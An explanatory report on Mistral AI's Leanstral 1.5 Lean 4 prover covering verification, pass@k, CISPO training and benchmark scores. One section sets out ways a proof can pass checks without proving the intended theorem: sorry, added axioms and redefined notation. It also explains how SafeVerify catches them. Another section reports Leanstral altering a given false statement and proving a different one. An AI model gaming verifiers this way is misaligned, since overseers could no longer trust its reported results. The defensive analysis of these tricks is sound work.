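# Leanstral 1.5: how much it improved on the March 2026 model and how it compares with other Lean 4 provers

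## The two Leanstral models and what counts as a solved problem

Leanstral is a line of AI models from the French company Mistral AI. The models write mathematical proofs and verified software in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mistral released the first Leanstral on 16 March 2026 and an updated version, Leanstral 1.5, at the start of July. Both have open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. Mistral published benchmark scores with each release, many of them counts or percentages of solved problems. Such scores are hard to interpret without knowing how strictly the proofs were checked and how many attempts the model had at each problem.

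### A one-line proof in Lean

A very small theorem in Lean looks like this:

```lean
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The text before the colon names the theorem. The statement, here an equation between natural numbers, sits between the colon and `:=`, and everything after `:=` is the proof. The keyword `by` introduces one or more tactics, which are commands that build a proof. The tactic `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves an equation when both sides compute to the same thing. Here Lean computes 1 + 1 as 2, which leaves 2 = 2.

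A tactic produces a proof term, which is a complete derivation in Lean's logic, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects that term. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on the subject, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions of Lean's logic and check them. Lean's documentation explains that a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole system, because the kernel checks every tactic's output. A language model's mistakes don't threaten it either, because the kernel applies the same rules to the model's proof, even if the proof is clumsy or the model found it by luck.

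Most interesting theorems build on earlier ones. A Lean proof about prime numbers or rings will normally import Mathlib, the community library of mathematics already formalised in Lean, and use its lemmas. A model that writes such proofs has to find the right lemmas as well as the right argument.

Lean also lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. If a user changes the example to claim that 1 + 1 = 3 and replaces `rfl` with `sorry`, the file still compiles, with a warning. The placeholder uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to Lean's documentation. People use `sorry` to sketch a long proof and fill in the parts later, but any theorem that still depends on it is unproved.

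An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, Lean provides three for reasoning that its type theory does not otherwise allow, all three are known to be consistent, and Lean records which axioms each proof depends on. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal when a relation divides a type into classes, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. Ordinary mathematics in Mathlib uses these axioms freely, so a proof that depends on them is not suspect.

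### The March model and Leanstral 1.5

In March 2026 Mistral AI presented the original Leanstral (Leanstral-2603) as the first open-source code agent designed for Lean 4. A code agent edits files and runs tools inside a project. Mistral described earlier provers as wrappers around large general models or as systems built for single mathematical problems.

The March model's card, Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026), lists 119 billion parameters, of which 6.5 billion are active, and a context window of 256,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Leanstral 1.5 has the same figures, although Mistral rounds the active parameters down to 6 billion in its announcements. Both models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

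The gap between total and active parameters comes from a mixture-of-experts design. Parts of the network are divided into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Leanstral 1.5 has 128 experts and uses four per token, according to the page that hosts its weights, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*. All 119 billion parameters must be held in memory, but each token takes roughly the computation of a 6.5-billion-parameter model, which is a large part of why Leanstral is cheap to run over long attempts. On the same page, Mistral recommends keeping the context at or below 200,000 tokens, and its sample configuration starts compaction (replacing earlier working text with a summary) at 168,000.

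The hosting page lists Leanstral-2603 as the base of Leanstral 1.5, so the new model continues from the March weights. Mistral's governance page lists the general-purpose Mistral Small 4 as the base of the March model's family. Since the parameter count did not change, a higher score in July must come from further training or different test conditions, such as a longer attempt or different software around the model.

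Mistral retired the March model on 30 June 2026 and named Leanstral 1.5 as its replacement. The new model's original card, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*, has the same date and lists it as an experimental "Labs" model priced at $0. The announcement, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), followed on 2 July with the weights and a free API. The governance page, Mistral AI's *Leanstral*, also gives 2 July as the release date. In August that page still listed both models as active, which conflicts with the retirement notice on the March card.

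Leanstral 1.5 did not stay current for long either. By late November its card, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), listed it as deprecated, meaning that Mistral is phasing it out. The deprecation date is 29 September 2026, less than three months after the announcement. The card lists no replacement, which is odd because, under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, the company announces a deprecation as soon as a replacement is available.

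One candidate is a minor update, version 1.5.1. *Labs Leanstral 1.5.1*, a listing by Opper, which resells access to models, says this version replaces the first 1.5 endpoint and keeps its design. Opper does not currently route requests to it, and the listing is weak evidence of what changed, if anything did. The other candidate is a successor built on a new base model. When Mistral launched its trillion-parameter Large 4 on 6 October, it said in *Introducing Mistral Large 4* that the model would be the foundation for a new generation of specialised models, without naming a Lean prover.

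The open weights are more useful than the hosted service for checking the July results, because the downloaded files do not change when Mistral updates or withdraws an endpoint. Following Mistral's instructions for running them means splitting the model across four GPUs. Anyone who tests the hosted model instead needs to record which version they tested.

### Why a file that compiles can still prove nothing

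Compiling is the obvious test of a Lean proof, and it is nearly sufficient when the person writing the proof works in good faith. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks. The first is a pair of blue ticks in the editor, which mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The ticks appear even if the proof depends on an earlier lemma that uses `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing `sorryAx`. For stricter checks, a tool called lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, and another called comparator builds the proof in a sandbox and compares its statement with a trusted copy.

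How far to go along that series depends on who wrote the proof. Lean's developers distinguish honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system, and place "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" in the malicious group. This classification is sensible even if the model has no intent, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, so a trick that passes will tend to recur.

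Two simple tricks are adding a new axiom and finishing a goal with `sorry`. *FLARE* (2026) explains that a file can compile with either one and still be unsound. The paper describes lean-lsp-mcp, a set of Lean tools for AI agents that includes a command to check for both. Mistral recommends using these tools with Leanstral, so the model can run this check on its own work before it stops.

A third trick leaves the axioms alone and changes what the statement means. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) gave an example that needs only two lines. The first line tells Lean to interpret the plus sign on natural numbers as multiplication. The second is

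```lean
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

which is now true, since 1 × 0 is 0. The file builds, lean4checker accepts it, the list of axioms is clean, and Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel has made no error. It checked a correct proof of a statement that a reader will misunderstand. Rute's concern was that models trained by reinforcement learning could find such exploits and learn to repeat them.

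Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* tests these defences against such tricks using seven small files, all of which build successfully. One is an honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms caught two of the six bad files. A third had skipped the kernel, and only a replay caught it. The other three altered definitions or types and passed every automated kernel check, including one by a second kernel written in Rust. Only reading the statement and its definitions caught those.

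Nobody can read every definition in every file that a model produces for a benchmark of several hundred problems. The practical alternative is to fix the correct statements in advance and compare each submission with them. *SafeVerify*, an open-source script, does this. It takes two compiled files. The target contains the agreed definitions and theorem statements, with `sorry` where the proofs should go, and the submission is meant to fill the gaps. The script then works through the following checks:

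1. It replays the contents of both files through the kernel, declaration by declaration. This catches a theorem that some code slipped into Lean's records without a kernel check. All later checks use the replayed versions.
2. For each declaration in the target, it looks for one in the submission with the same name, the same kind (theorem or definition, for instance) and the same type. The type of a theorem is its statement, so a prover cannot substitute an easier claim.
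3. It compares the bodies of definitions, which have to match. The exception is a definition that depends on `sorry` in the target, since the submission is supposed to complete it.
4. It collects the axioms behind every definition and theorem in the submission and rejects anything except `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. A leftover `sorry` fails here because of `sorryAx`.
5. It rejects definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe`. A function that never finishes can otherwise satisfy a type without computing anything, which is mainly a risk in programming tasks.

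Rute's example fails at the second step if the target is `1 + 0 = 0` with the ordinary plus sign. The two statements look the same on screen, but the plus sign refers to a different operation in each, and Lean's internal form records which one.

The exception in the third step also covers a finished function in the target that calls an unfinished one. The finished function depends on `sorry` too, so a submission may rewrite its body. The script's developers point this out and suggest restructuring the target if the function has to stay fixed.

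SafeVerify leaves some checks to other tools. It replays the submitted file but not the files it imports, so it assumes that Mathlib and any other imported libraries are correct. It does not look for keywords such as `implemented_by` and `extern`, which make Lean run different code from the code in the definition. It cannot undo damage from code that runs while Lean compiles the submission, so the developers advise compiling in a sandbox. SafeVerify rejects any proof that uses the tactic `native_decide`, because the tactic settles a question by running compiled code, which leaves no proof term for the kernel and adds an axiom of its own. This is stricter than some users would want.

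A misformalised statement is a Lean statement that differs in meaning from the original problem. It may be trivially easy or false. Comparison with the target cannot catch this error, because the target itself is wrong. A proof of an easy misformalised statement therefore passes all five checks and counts as a solved problem.

Mistral uses its own fork of *SafeVerify*, a separately maintained copy of the script. The fork's README contains the same list of checks as the original and no mention of changes by Mistral. It lacks the original's passages on `native_decide` and on attacks during compilation, possibly only because Mistral copied an older version. Finding out whether the two versions behave differently would require comparing their code.

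It is also unclear where Mistral used the fork. The July announcement mentions it only when describing training, where it makes the final check on the model's work in a file system with a list of target theorems. In a second training environment, the model submits one proof after another and reads the compiler's errors, and the only stated condition for success is that the proof compiles. Mistral does not name a checker where it reports the benchmark scores. It would make sense to use the fork there too, but that Mistral did so is an assumption.

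The stricter check rejects some of Leanstral's proofs. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that links mathematical reasoning to Lean and reports a test of Leanstral on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American school competition. During the model's own work, 54.73% of the distinct results Lean returned contained an error or a tool failure. Leanstral repaired many of these itself. The proofs that then failed the external check did so mainly because they had unfinished goals or violated SafeVerify's rules. Counting every problem the model reported as finished would have overstated the number solved.

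### How pass@k counts attempts

A language model that chooses its words partly at random may fail a problem once and solve it the next time. Evaluators therefore report pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made this measure standard when it tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on 164 short tasks.

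The direct way to measure pass@8 is to run eight attempts at each problem and see whether any succeeds. This gives a noisy result, since another eight attempts might go differently. Chen and colleagues instead ran a larger number of attempts n on each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. They then averaged the result over all problems. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures, so subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

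Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a theorem and two of them pass the checker. There are C(16, 8) = 12,870 ways to pick eight attempts, and C(14, 8) = 3,003 of those choices include neither success. The estimate of pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 0.77. For a single attempt, the same formula gives 2/16, or 0.125.

A tempting shortcut takes the single-attempt rate p and calculates 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues showed that this is biased. The curve bends downwards as p rises, so random errors in p pull the average result below the true value. For the same 16 attempts the two methods give:

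| k | Standard estimator | Shortcut from p = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| 8 | 0.767 | 0.656 |

The standard estimator has no such bias, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof. Any k of the n attempts are a fair sample of k attempts, so each group of k gives the correct pass@k on average, and so does the mean over all such groups. The paper also proves that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k, so four attempts per problem can't give an unbiased estimate of pass@8.

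If n equals k, the estimator is 1 for a problem with at least one success and 0 otherwise, so the score becomes a count of solved problems. Mistral reports its PutnamBench result this way, at pass@8.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the same model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) emphasises this condition, along with a reasonably large n. Within one attempt, a prover like Leanstral may submit a proof, read Lean's errors and revise many times. Those revisions are not separate attempts, because each depends on the one before. A pass@1 score for such a prover can therefore include dozens of failed compilations, whereas pass@1 for a model that writes a single proof without feedback includes none. A pass@k score means little without the token budget, which is the most text a model may read and write in one attempt.

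Chen and colleagues showed how much increasing k alone can raise a model's score. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of the tasks with one sample per task, and 77.5% with 100 samples per task and unit tests to identify a correct one. They noted that the 77.5% figure assumes an oracle that can identify a correct sample, which programmers often don't have. Choosing the sample in which the model had the highest average confidence raised the score to only 44.5%. Pass@k suits formal proof better, because the checker can identify a valid proof and the user needs only one.

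Comparing one system's pass@8 score with another's pass@1 score is misleading unless both are labeled. A prover with a 0.2 probability of solving any problem in a benchmark on each attempt would score 83% at pass@8, while a stronger prover with a probability of 0.5 would score 50% at pass@1. With eight attempts per problem, the stronger prover would score 99.6%.

Readers also can't convert one measure into the other, because the conversion depends on how successes are spread across problems, which a published average doesn't show. A prover that always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at both pass@1 and pass@8, but another prover with the same pass@1 score could score higher at pass@8.

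Extra attempts also cost money. In Mistral's March test on work from the Fermat's Last Theorem project, running the whole benchmark cost $18 with one attempt per task, $145 with eight and $290 with sixteen. Several attempts can still be good value compared with a single run of an expensive rival, as Mistral argued, but that compares what each model achieves for a given sum, not how often it succeeds on a single try.

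## How Leanstral 1.5 was trained and how it works through a proof

Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 in three stages: mid-training, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with the CISPO algorithm. The July announcement describes two reinforcement learning environments but gives no training data, settings, or ablations (tests that change one part of the training and measure the effect). In March, Mistral AI promised a technical report on its training approach, but the July announcement does not mention it.

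Without ablations, nobody outside Mistral can attribute a gain in score to a particular training change. Mistral trained Leanstral 1.5 starting from the March model's weights and does not say whether that model had already gone through the same three stages.

### Mid-training and supervised fine-tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next token across a huge, general body of text. Mid-training continues this training on a smaller, cleaner collection closer to the intended task. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of the behaviour its developers want, such as complete records of successful proof attempts.

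*daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents mid-training and fine-tuning for a different Lean prover. The mid-training corpus has 33.7 billion tokens. Much of it teaches separate skills: some documents split a theorem into lemmas, others compare several tactics from the same point in a proof, and others pair a failed proof with a diagnosis and a repair. The rest records agents using tools and reading Lean's output. For fine-tuning, the team collected about 36,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

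The team trained the same base models with and without mid-training, a comparison that is missing for Leanstral. For Qwen3-8B, mid-training added an average of 13.7 percentage points at pass@1 across three benchmarks. For the newer Qwen3.5 models at pass@8, it raised the PutnamBench score from 22.3% to 24.9% at 9 billion parameters and from 24.3% to 26.5% at 35 billion. Part of the difference in gains comes from using different benchmarks and numbers of attempts, so these figures give little basis for estimating how much mid-training helped Leanstral, which started from a model already specialized in Lean.

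The type of data also mattered: 8.4 billion tokens of agent records helped more than 25.3 billion tokens of skill exercises on two of three benchmarks. On FATE-M, a set of textbook algebra exercises, the agent records raised the score from 88.4% to 92.2%, while the skill exercises raised it to 89.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent records helped because they resemble what the model encounters when proving theorems. Their prover was not trained with reinforcement learning, so the study does not test this last stage of Mistral's training.

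### Reinforcement learning with CISPO

In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts, and training raises the probability of the text in the better ones. This needs no example proofs, only a way to tell success from failure, and Lean provides one. The AI company MiniMax introduced CISPO, short for clipped importance sampling policy optimization, in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). The algorithm adjusts the model to maximise this objective:

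```
J(θ) = E[ 1/(|o_1| + … + |o_G|) · Σ_i Σ_t  sg(r̂_it) · A_i · log π_θ(o_it | q, o_i,<t) ]

r_it = π_θ(o_it | q, o_i,<t) / π_old(o_it | q, o_i,<t)
r̂_it = clip( r_it, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high )
```

Here q is a problem and o_1 to o_G are G attempts at it. π_θ(…) is the probability the current model assigns to token t of attempt i, given the problem and the text so far. Training usually makes several updates from one batch of attempts, so the current model soon differs from π_old, the older version that generated them. The importance weight r_it corrects for this difference. Clipping keeps the weight within a fixed range, and sg (stop-gradient) treats the clipped weight as a constant during training.

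The advantage A_i measures how much better an attempt did than the others at the same problem. It is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts at a theorem succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal, so the model can't learn from comparing them.

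CISPO differs from two earlier algorithms, PPO and GRPO, in what it clips. For each token, those algorithms use

```
min( r_it · A_i,  clip(r_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i )
```

Once a token from a successful attempt has a weight above 1 + ε, this expression is constant, and the token stops affecting the update. The same happens to a token from a failed attempt once its weight falls below 1 − ε. CISPO caps the weight, but the token still contributes to the update through the logarithm of its probability.

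If a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.03 since the attempt, its weight is 3. With an advantage of 1.73 and ε at 0.2, PPO fixes its expression at 1.2 × 1.73, so the token has no further influence. If CISPO caps the weight at 2, the token keeps pushing the model in the same direction, with a strength of 2 × 1.73 instead of 3 × 1.73.

MiniMax developed CISPO after finding that GRPO dropped rare but useful tokens, such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a change of direction in a chain of reasoning. The base model gave these tokens low probabilities, so their weights rose quickly, and clipping removed them after the first of 16 rounds of updates. In Lean, an uncommon lemma or a switch of proof strategy may have a similarly low probability, which would make CISPO a sensible choice for a prover, but Mistral does not explain why it chose the algorithm.

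*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the method as a trade-off in which clipping the importance weights introduces some bias but reduces variance, and every token keeps its gradient. The book adds that these weights are often unstable in large mixture-of-experts models, the type that both MiniMax and Mistral train.

In MiniMax's own test on the base model Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, on the 2024 AIME in half as many training steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance of recent algorithms for language models. Neither result measures CISPO's effect on Leanstral.

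The limits on the weight are adjustable, and Mistral does not publish the values it used. MiniMax tuned only the upper limit in its first version. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a later version with a lower limit of zero, which has the same effect because the weight is a ratio of probabilities and cannot be negative.

### The two training environments

The first environment is a conversation with the Lean compiler. The model receives a theorem statement and has to prove or disprove it. An attempt at a simple identity might begin like this:

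```lean
theorem swap (a b c : Nat) : a + b + c = a + c + b := by
  rw [Nat.add_assoc]
```

The tactic `rw` rewrites the goal with a known equation, in this case the one for moving brackets. Lean rejects the proof as unfinished and reports the remaining goal, `a + (b + c) = a + c + b`. The model can see from this that it still needs to exchange b and c and move the brackets back, so its next submission might be

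```lean
theorem swap (a b c : Nat) : a + b + c = a + c + b := by
  rw [Nat.add_assoc, Nat.add_comm b c, ← Nat.add_assoc]
```

which compiles. According to Mistral AI, the loop continues until the model solves the problem or exhausts its budget. Mistral does not publish the reward formula, but a compiled proof counts as success.

The option to disprove makes the false statements in collections of formal problems usable for training, by letting the model prove their negations. If the model could only prove statements, every attempt at a false one would fail, and the whole group of attempts would provide no training signal. This is a likely reason for the design, though Mistral does not give one.

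In the second environment, the model works as a code agent in a file system. It starts with files and a list of theorems to prove, some of which may already have half-finished proofs in a repository. It can edit the files, run bash commands and query the Lean language server, which gives code editors information about Lean code. The server reports the open goals at a given line, the errors in the file and the type of any expression. The model can therefore inspect one step of a proof without submitting the whole proof.

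On a long task in this environment, the model might read the surrounding files and look for relevant lemmas, then write an auxiliary lemma, check it, and use it in the main proof. If the working text grows too long, compaction shortens it and the attempt continues. At the end, Mistral's fork of *SafeVerify* checks the target theorems. Mistral does not state what ends an unsuccessful attempt here, although a token budget or time limit would be normal.

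Mistral has not published records of how Leanstral divides its effort among these actions, but Zhu and colleagues have published such records for their own agents on PutnamBench. Searches for existing results made up more than half of all tool calls in the first five turns. By turns 21 to 30, checking and editing accounted for about 55% to 57% of calls. After a failed check, only 3% to 7% of edits immediately produced a complete proof, depending on the model.

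### Compaction in long attempts

The context window limits how much text a model can process at once, including Lean's messages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Leanstral's longest attempts on PutnamBench have a budget of 4 million tokens, far more than its window holds, so they depend on compaction. Mistral AI's sample configuration sets the compaction threshold at 168,000 tokens, which is 32,000 below the recommended limit of 200,000. Its sample code limits each response to 32,000 tokens, so a response that begins just below the threshold still fits.

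*KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula for the number of compactions:

m = N / (B − r)

N is the number of tokens in the attempt, B is the threshold and r is the number of tokens kept after each compaction. If compaction kept nothing, a 4-million-token attempt would need about 24 compactions (4,000,000 / 168,000). The real number is higher because the summary and any retained text take up part of the window.

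Mistral's AVL-tree proof took 2.7 million tokens and 22 compactions, or about 123,000 new tokens per compaction. With a threshold of 168,000 tokens, that puts r, the retained text, at roughly 45,000 tokens. At the same rate, an attempt of 4 million tokens would need about 33 compactions. The server would also have to reprocess the retained text after each one, about 1.5 million tokens in total.

This estimate assumes that Mistral used the sample threshold and counted tokens the same way for both figures. If the budget covers only the text the model writes, Lean's messages fill the context without using up the budget, and the attempt needs more compactions than estimated.

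A summary can lose details, such as why an earlier approach failed, but the files on disk don't change, so the model can still open a half-finished proof or a lemma it wrote a million tokens earlier. Zhu and colleagues kept the original theorem, the current proof and recent exchanges in full, and replaced older exchanges with extracts from the tool results. Allowing up to eight such compactions raised their 35-billion-parameter model's pass@1 score on FATE-H, a harder algebra benchmark, from 16.3% to 42.0%, and their 9-billion-parameter model's from 16.7% to 28.0%. These gains reflect both longer attempts and the quality of the retained text.

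Mistral also included compaction in training, since attempts in the code agent environment can require several rounds of it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes one way to do this, in which each training example pairs the text currently in the context with the model's next action. The method works the same whether that text is a full record or a shortened one. Mistral does not say whether it used this method.

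### Leanstral's errors on 30 competition problems

*Magenta*, the September 2026 study that used Leanstral 1.5 as one component of a larger system, gives the most detailed outside account of the model at work. The researchers ran it through Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, with Mistral's suggested context and compaction settings and a limit of 4 million output tokens per attempt. They did not test the March model, so the study does not measure how much Leanstral improved.

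The 2026 AIME problems come in ordinary mathematical English and have numerical answers. The system handles each one in several steps:

1. A language model, the reasoner, writes an informal solution and gives an answer.
2. A second model turns the question and that answer into a Lean statement.
3. A third model judges whether the statement matches the question and answer. If it does not, the second model tries again.
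4. Leanstral receives the question, the informal solution and the Lean statement, and writes a proof.
5. Lean and SafeVerify check the proof. After a failure, another judge decides whether the mathematics or the Lean code is at fault, and the system returns to the reasoner or to Leanstral accordingly.

Leanstral therefore had natural-language guidance, with instructions to follow the supplied solution and not look for a different proof. The test mainly measures how well the model turns an argument into Lean, and only slightly its ability to find one.

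The system eventually verified all 30 problems, both with Leanstral as the prover and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. The settings allowed up to 4,096 proof attempts for each accepted statement, so these scores can't be compared with pass@1 or pass@8 results. Leanstral solved 42% of the problems without a failed outside check, compared with 17% for Codex. The 42% figure is probably an average or an approximation, since 12 of 30 problems is 40% and 13 is 43%.

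Leanstral's verified proofs were also about half as long, at roughly 11,000 tokens against 20,000. But its lower number of failed checks depends on many internal calls within each attempt. Successful attempts took a median of about 300 calls, and up to 3,000 for the hardest problem. Codex did better when the researchers counted those calls. Codex's internal steps are not visible, so the researchers could not establish which prover used less computation overall.

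Lean's results contained errors 54.73% of the time during this internal work. The share of proofs that failed is a separate measure, because each check of an unfinished proof can produce an error, so an agent that checks often will see many errors before it reaches a correct proof. The table below compares the main kinds of error in Leanstral's internal work with those that reached the outside checker. Percentages in the first column are out of all internal results with errors, and those in the other two are out of all failed outside checks.

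| Kind of error | Leanstral, internal | Leanstral, outside | Codex, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tactic or unfinished goal | 42.70 | 63.78 | 30.28 |
| Forbidden construct | – | 26.77 | – |
| Unknown name or misuse of a library | 15.19 | – | 15.31 |
| Tool or runtime failure | 13.68 | – | 2.16 |
| Syntax error | 8.18 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Type mismatch | 6.70 | – | 45.92 |
| Time or resource limit | 5.72 | 8.66 | 2.66 |

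Leanstral corrected its wrong names and type mismatches before submitting, whereas those two kinds of error made up more than 60% of Codex's failed checks. Most of Leanstral's remaining failures were unfinished proofs. Forbidden constructs were the second largest group, probably because ordinary compiler feedback does not flag all of them. The instructions may have contributed, since they allowed the tactic `native_decide` if the informal solution explicitly relied on exhaustive computation, but the final check always rejected it.

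One printed example shows how a prover can go wrong when given a false statement. The problem asks how many functions from a six-element set onto itself return every element to its starting place after six applications. The reasoner misread this as seven applications and answered 1. The Lean statement kept six applications but gave the count as 1, which is false. As printed, Leanstral's proof changes the six to a seven, so it proves a true statement but not the one Leanstral was given. The system sent the problem back to the reasoner, which found the correct answer, 396, and Leanstral then proved the corrected statement.

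The researchers also tested how much the error messages helped in the outer loop by discarding them and generating a new proof each time. With the smallest reasoner, this solved 29 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with all 30 when the system used the messages. In the one failure, the initial answer was wrong, so no new proof could have succeeded. The difference was much larger on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the system verified one solution with fresh attempts and all six with feedback. However, it made only 8 to 16 fresh attempts per problem, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the messages.

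## Comparing the two models on work from the Fermat's Last Theorem project

FLTEval is the only benchmark on which Mistral published scores for both Leanstral models, so it is the only direct measure of how much the July model improved. Its tasks come from a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. They are closer to a Lean contributor's everyday work than competition problems are, because the model has to use definitions and lemmas that other people wrote for the project.

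Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard leads the project to formalize a proof in Lean. The project's repository page, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, lists public research funding until September 2029. Contributors propose changes through pull requests, sets of edits that maintainers review before adding them to the shared code.

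### What a model has to complete

In March, Mistral AI described the task as completing all the formal proofs in each pull request and correctly defining any new mathematical concepts. The July announcement has only a one-sentence description, which adds no detail about the method.

The titles of the project's pull requests give an idea of the work involved. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / imperialcollegelondon/flt issues and pull requests* lists one that completed "a few sorries" in a file on module topology and another that proved a lemma called `Hurwitz.exists_near`. Others update Mathlib, fix a LaTeX error or revise the blueprint, the project's written plan of definitions and lemmas, and contain little or nothing to prove. The repository had 744 pull requests around December 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, but Mistral must have left many of them out.

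Some work on the project requires new definitions as well as proofs. In *LLM generation of proofs in FLT project?*, Buzzard (2024) described an exercise with about twenty linked items in the blueprint, which introduced two new rings, ZHat and QHat. Buzzard had proved their basic properties informally and stated all of these properties in Lean, but some of the Lean proofs were still missing.

ZHat also shows why definitions are harder to score than proofs. An element of ZHat assigns a remainder to every positive integer, and the remainders must be consistent. For example, a remainder of 5 modulo 6 forces a remainder of 2 modulo 3. If a model leaves out the consistency condition, the result is still a ring, so Lean accepts the definition. The mistake appears only when someone tries to prove a theorem that depends on the condition, such as the theorem that doubling a nonzero element of ZHat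 never gives zero. This fails in the larger ring, where an element can have remainder 1 modulo 2 and remainder 0 modulo every other integer.

Mistral does not explain how FLTEval decides whether a definition is correct. *SafeVerify* would not be enough, because it accepts any body of the right type for a definition that the target file leaves as `sorry`. A reasonable method would be to require the pull request's theorems to hold for the model's definition. This works well if those theorems rule out the plausible wrong definitions, which is less likely when the pull request contains few theorems.

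### Estimating the number of tasks

Neither announcement gives the number of tasks or specifies whether a partly finished pull request earns partial credit. The phrase "all formal proofs" suggests that partial work earns none. If every task is graded pass or fail, and each Claude score comes from one run, the published percentages limit how many tasks there could be.

In March, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 23.7. Allowing for rounding, these scores differ by at most 0.8 points. One task is therefore worth at most 0.8 points, so the benchmark has at least 125 tasks. The only total below 250 that fits both scores and Claude Opus 4.6's 39.6 is 139, with 32, 33 and 55 tasks solved. Leanstral 1.5's 43.2 at pass@8 also fits, as 60 out of 139.

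The March model's 31.9 at pass@16 does not match a whole number of tasks out of 139, since 44 tasks would be 31.7% and 45 would be 32.4%. There could still be 139 tasks if Mistral estimated the score from more than 16 attempts. The total is therefore a plausible guess, useful mainly for judging how many tasks a difference of a few points represents. Mistral AI announced in July that FLTEval was now fully open source, so anyone with the released files can count the tasks.

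### Scores and costs

Mistral ran the March tests in Vibe without modifying it for the evaluation. Using the same harness for every model removes one source of variation, but Vibe may still favour Leanstral, because Mistral built a Leanstral mode into it and trained the March model to work well with the lean-lsp-mcp tools. As far as is known, the Claude models had no such preparation, and they might have scored differently in Anthropic's own coding agent.

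The table combines the March and July results. Cost is the total for running the benchmark, and cost per point is that total divided by the score. Since every model was tested on the same tasks, cost per point is proportional to cost per solved problem. The Leanstral 1.5 costs are estimates from Mistral's comparison with Opus.

| Model | Attempts per task | Score | Cost | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
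| Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 23.0 | $184 | $8.00 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 23.7 | $549 | $23.16 |
| Opus 4.6 | 1 | 39.6 | $1,650 | $41.67 |
| March model | 1 | 21.9 | $18 | $0.82 |
| March model | 2 | 26.3 | $36 | $1.37 |
| March model | 4 | 29.3 | $72 | $2.46 |
| March model | 8 | 31.0 | $145 | $4.68 |
| March model | 16 | 31.9 | $290 | $9.09 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 1 | 28.9 | about $29 | about $1.02 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 8 | 43.2 | about $236 | about $5.46 |

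Mistral did not label the Claude scores with a number of attempts. It also left the March model's single-attempt score unlabelled, so the Claude scores are probably for one attempt per task too.

On a single attempt, the score rose from 21.9 to 28.9, a gain of 7.0 points, or about 32%. Across 139 tasks, that would be about ten more pull requests completed in an average run. One attempt with the new model scores almost as well as four attempts with the old one.

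The gain at pass@8 is either 12.2 or 11.3 points, because Mistral's two announcements give different scores for the March model. The March announcement lists 31.0 for 8 attempts and 31.9 for 16, while the July announcement gives 31.9 for 8. Mistral may have tested the old model again, but then the single-attempt score would probably have changed too, and it is 21.9 in both announcements. More likely, someone copied the 16-attempt score by mistake, in which case the correct gain is 12.2 points.

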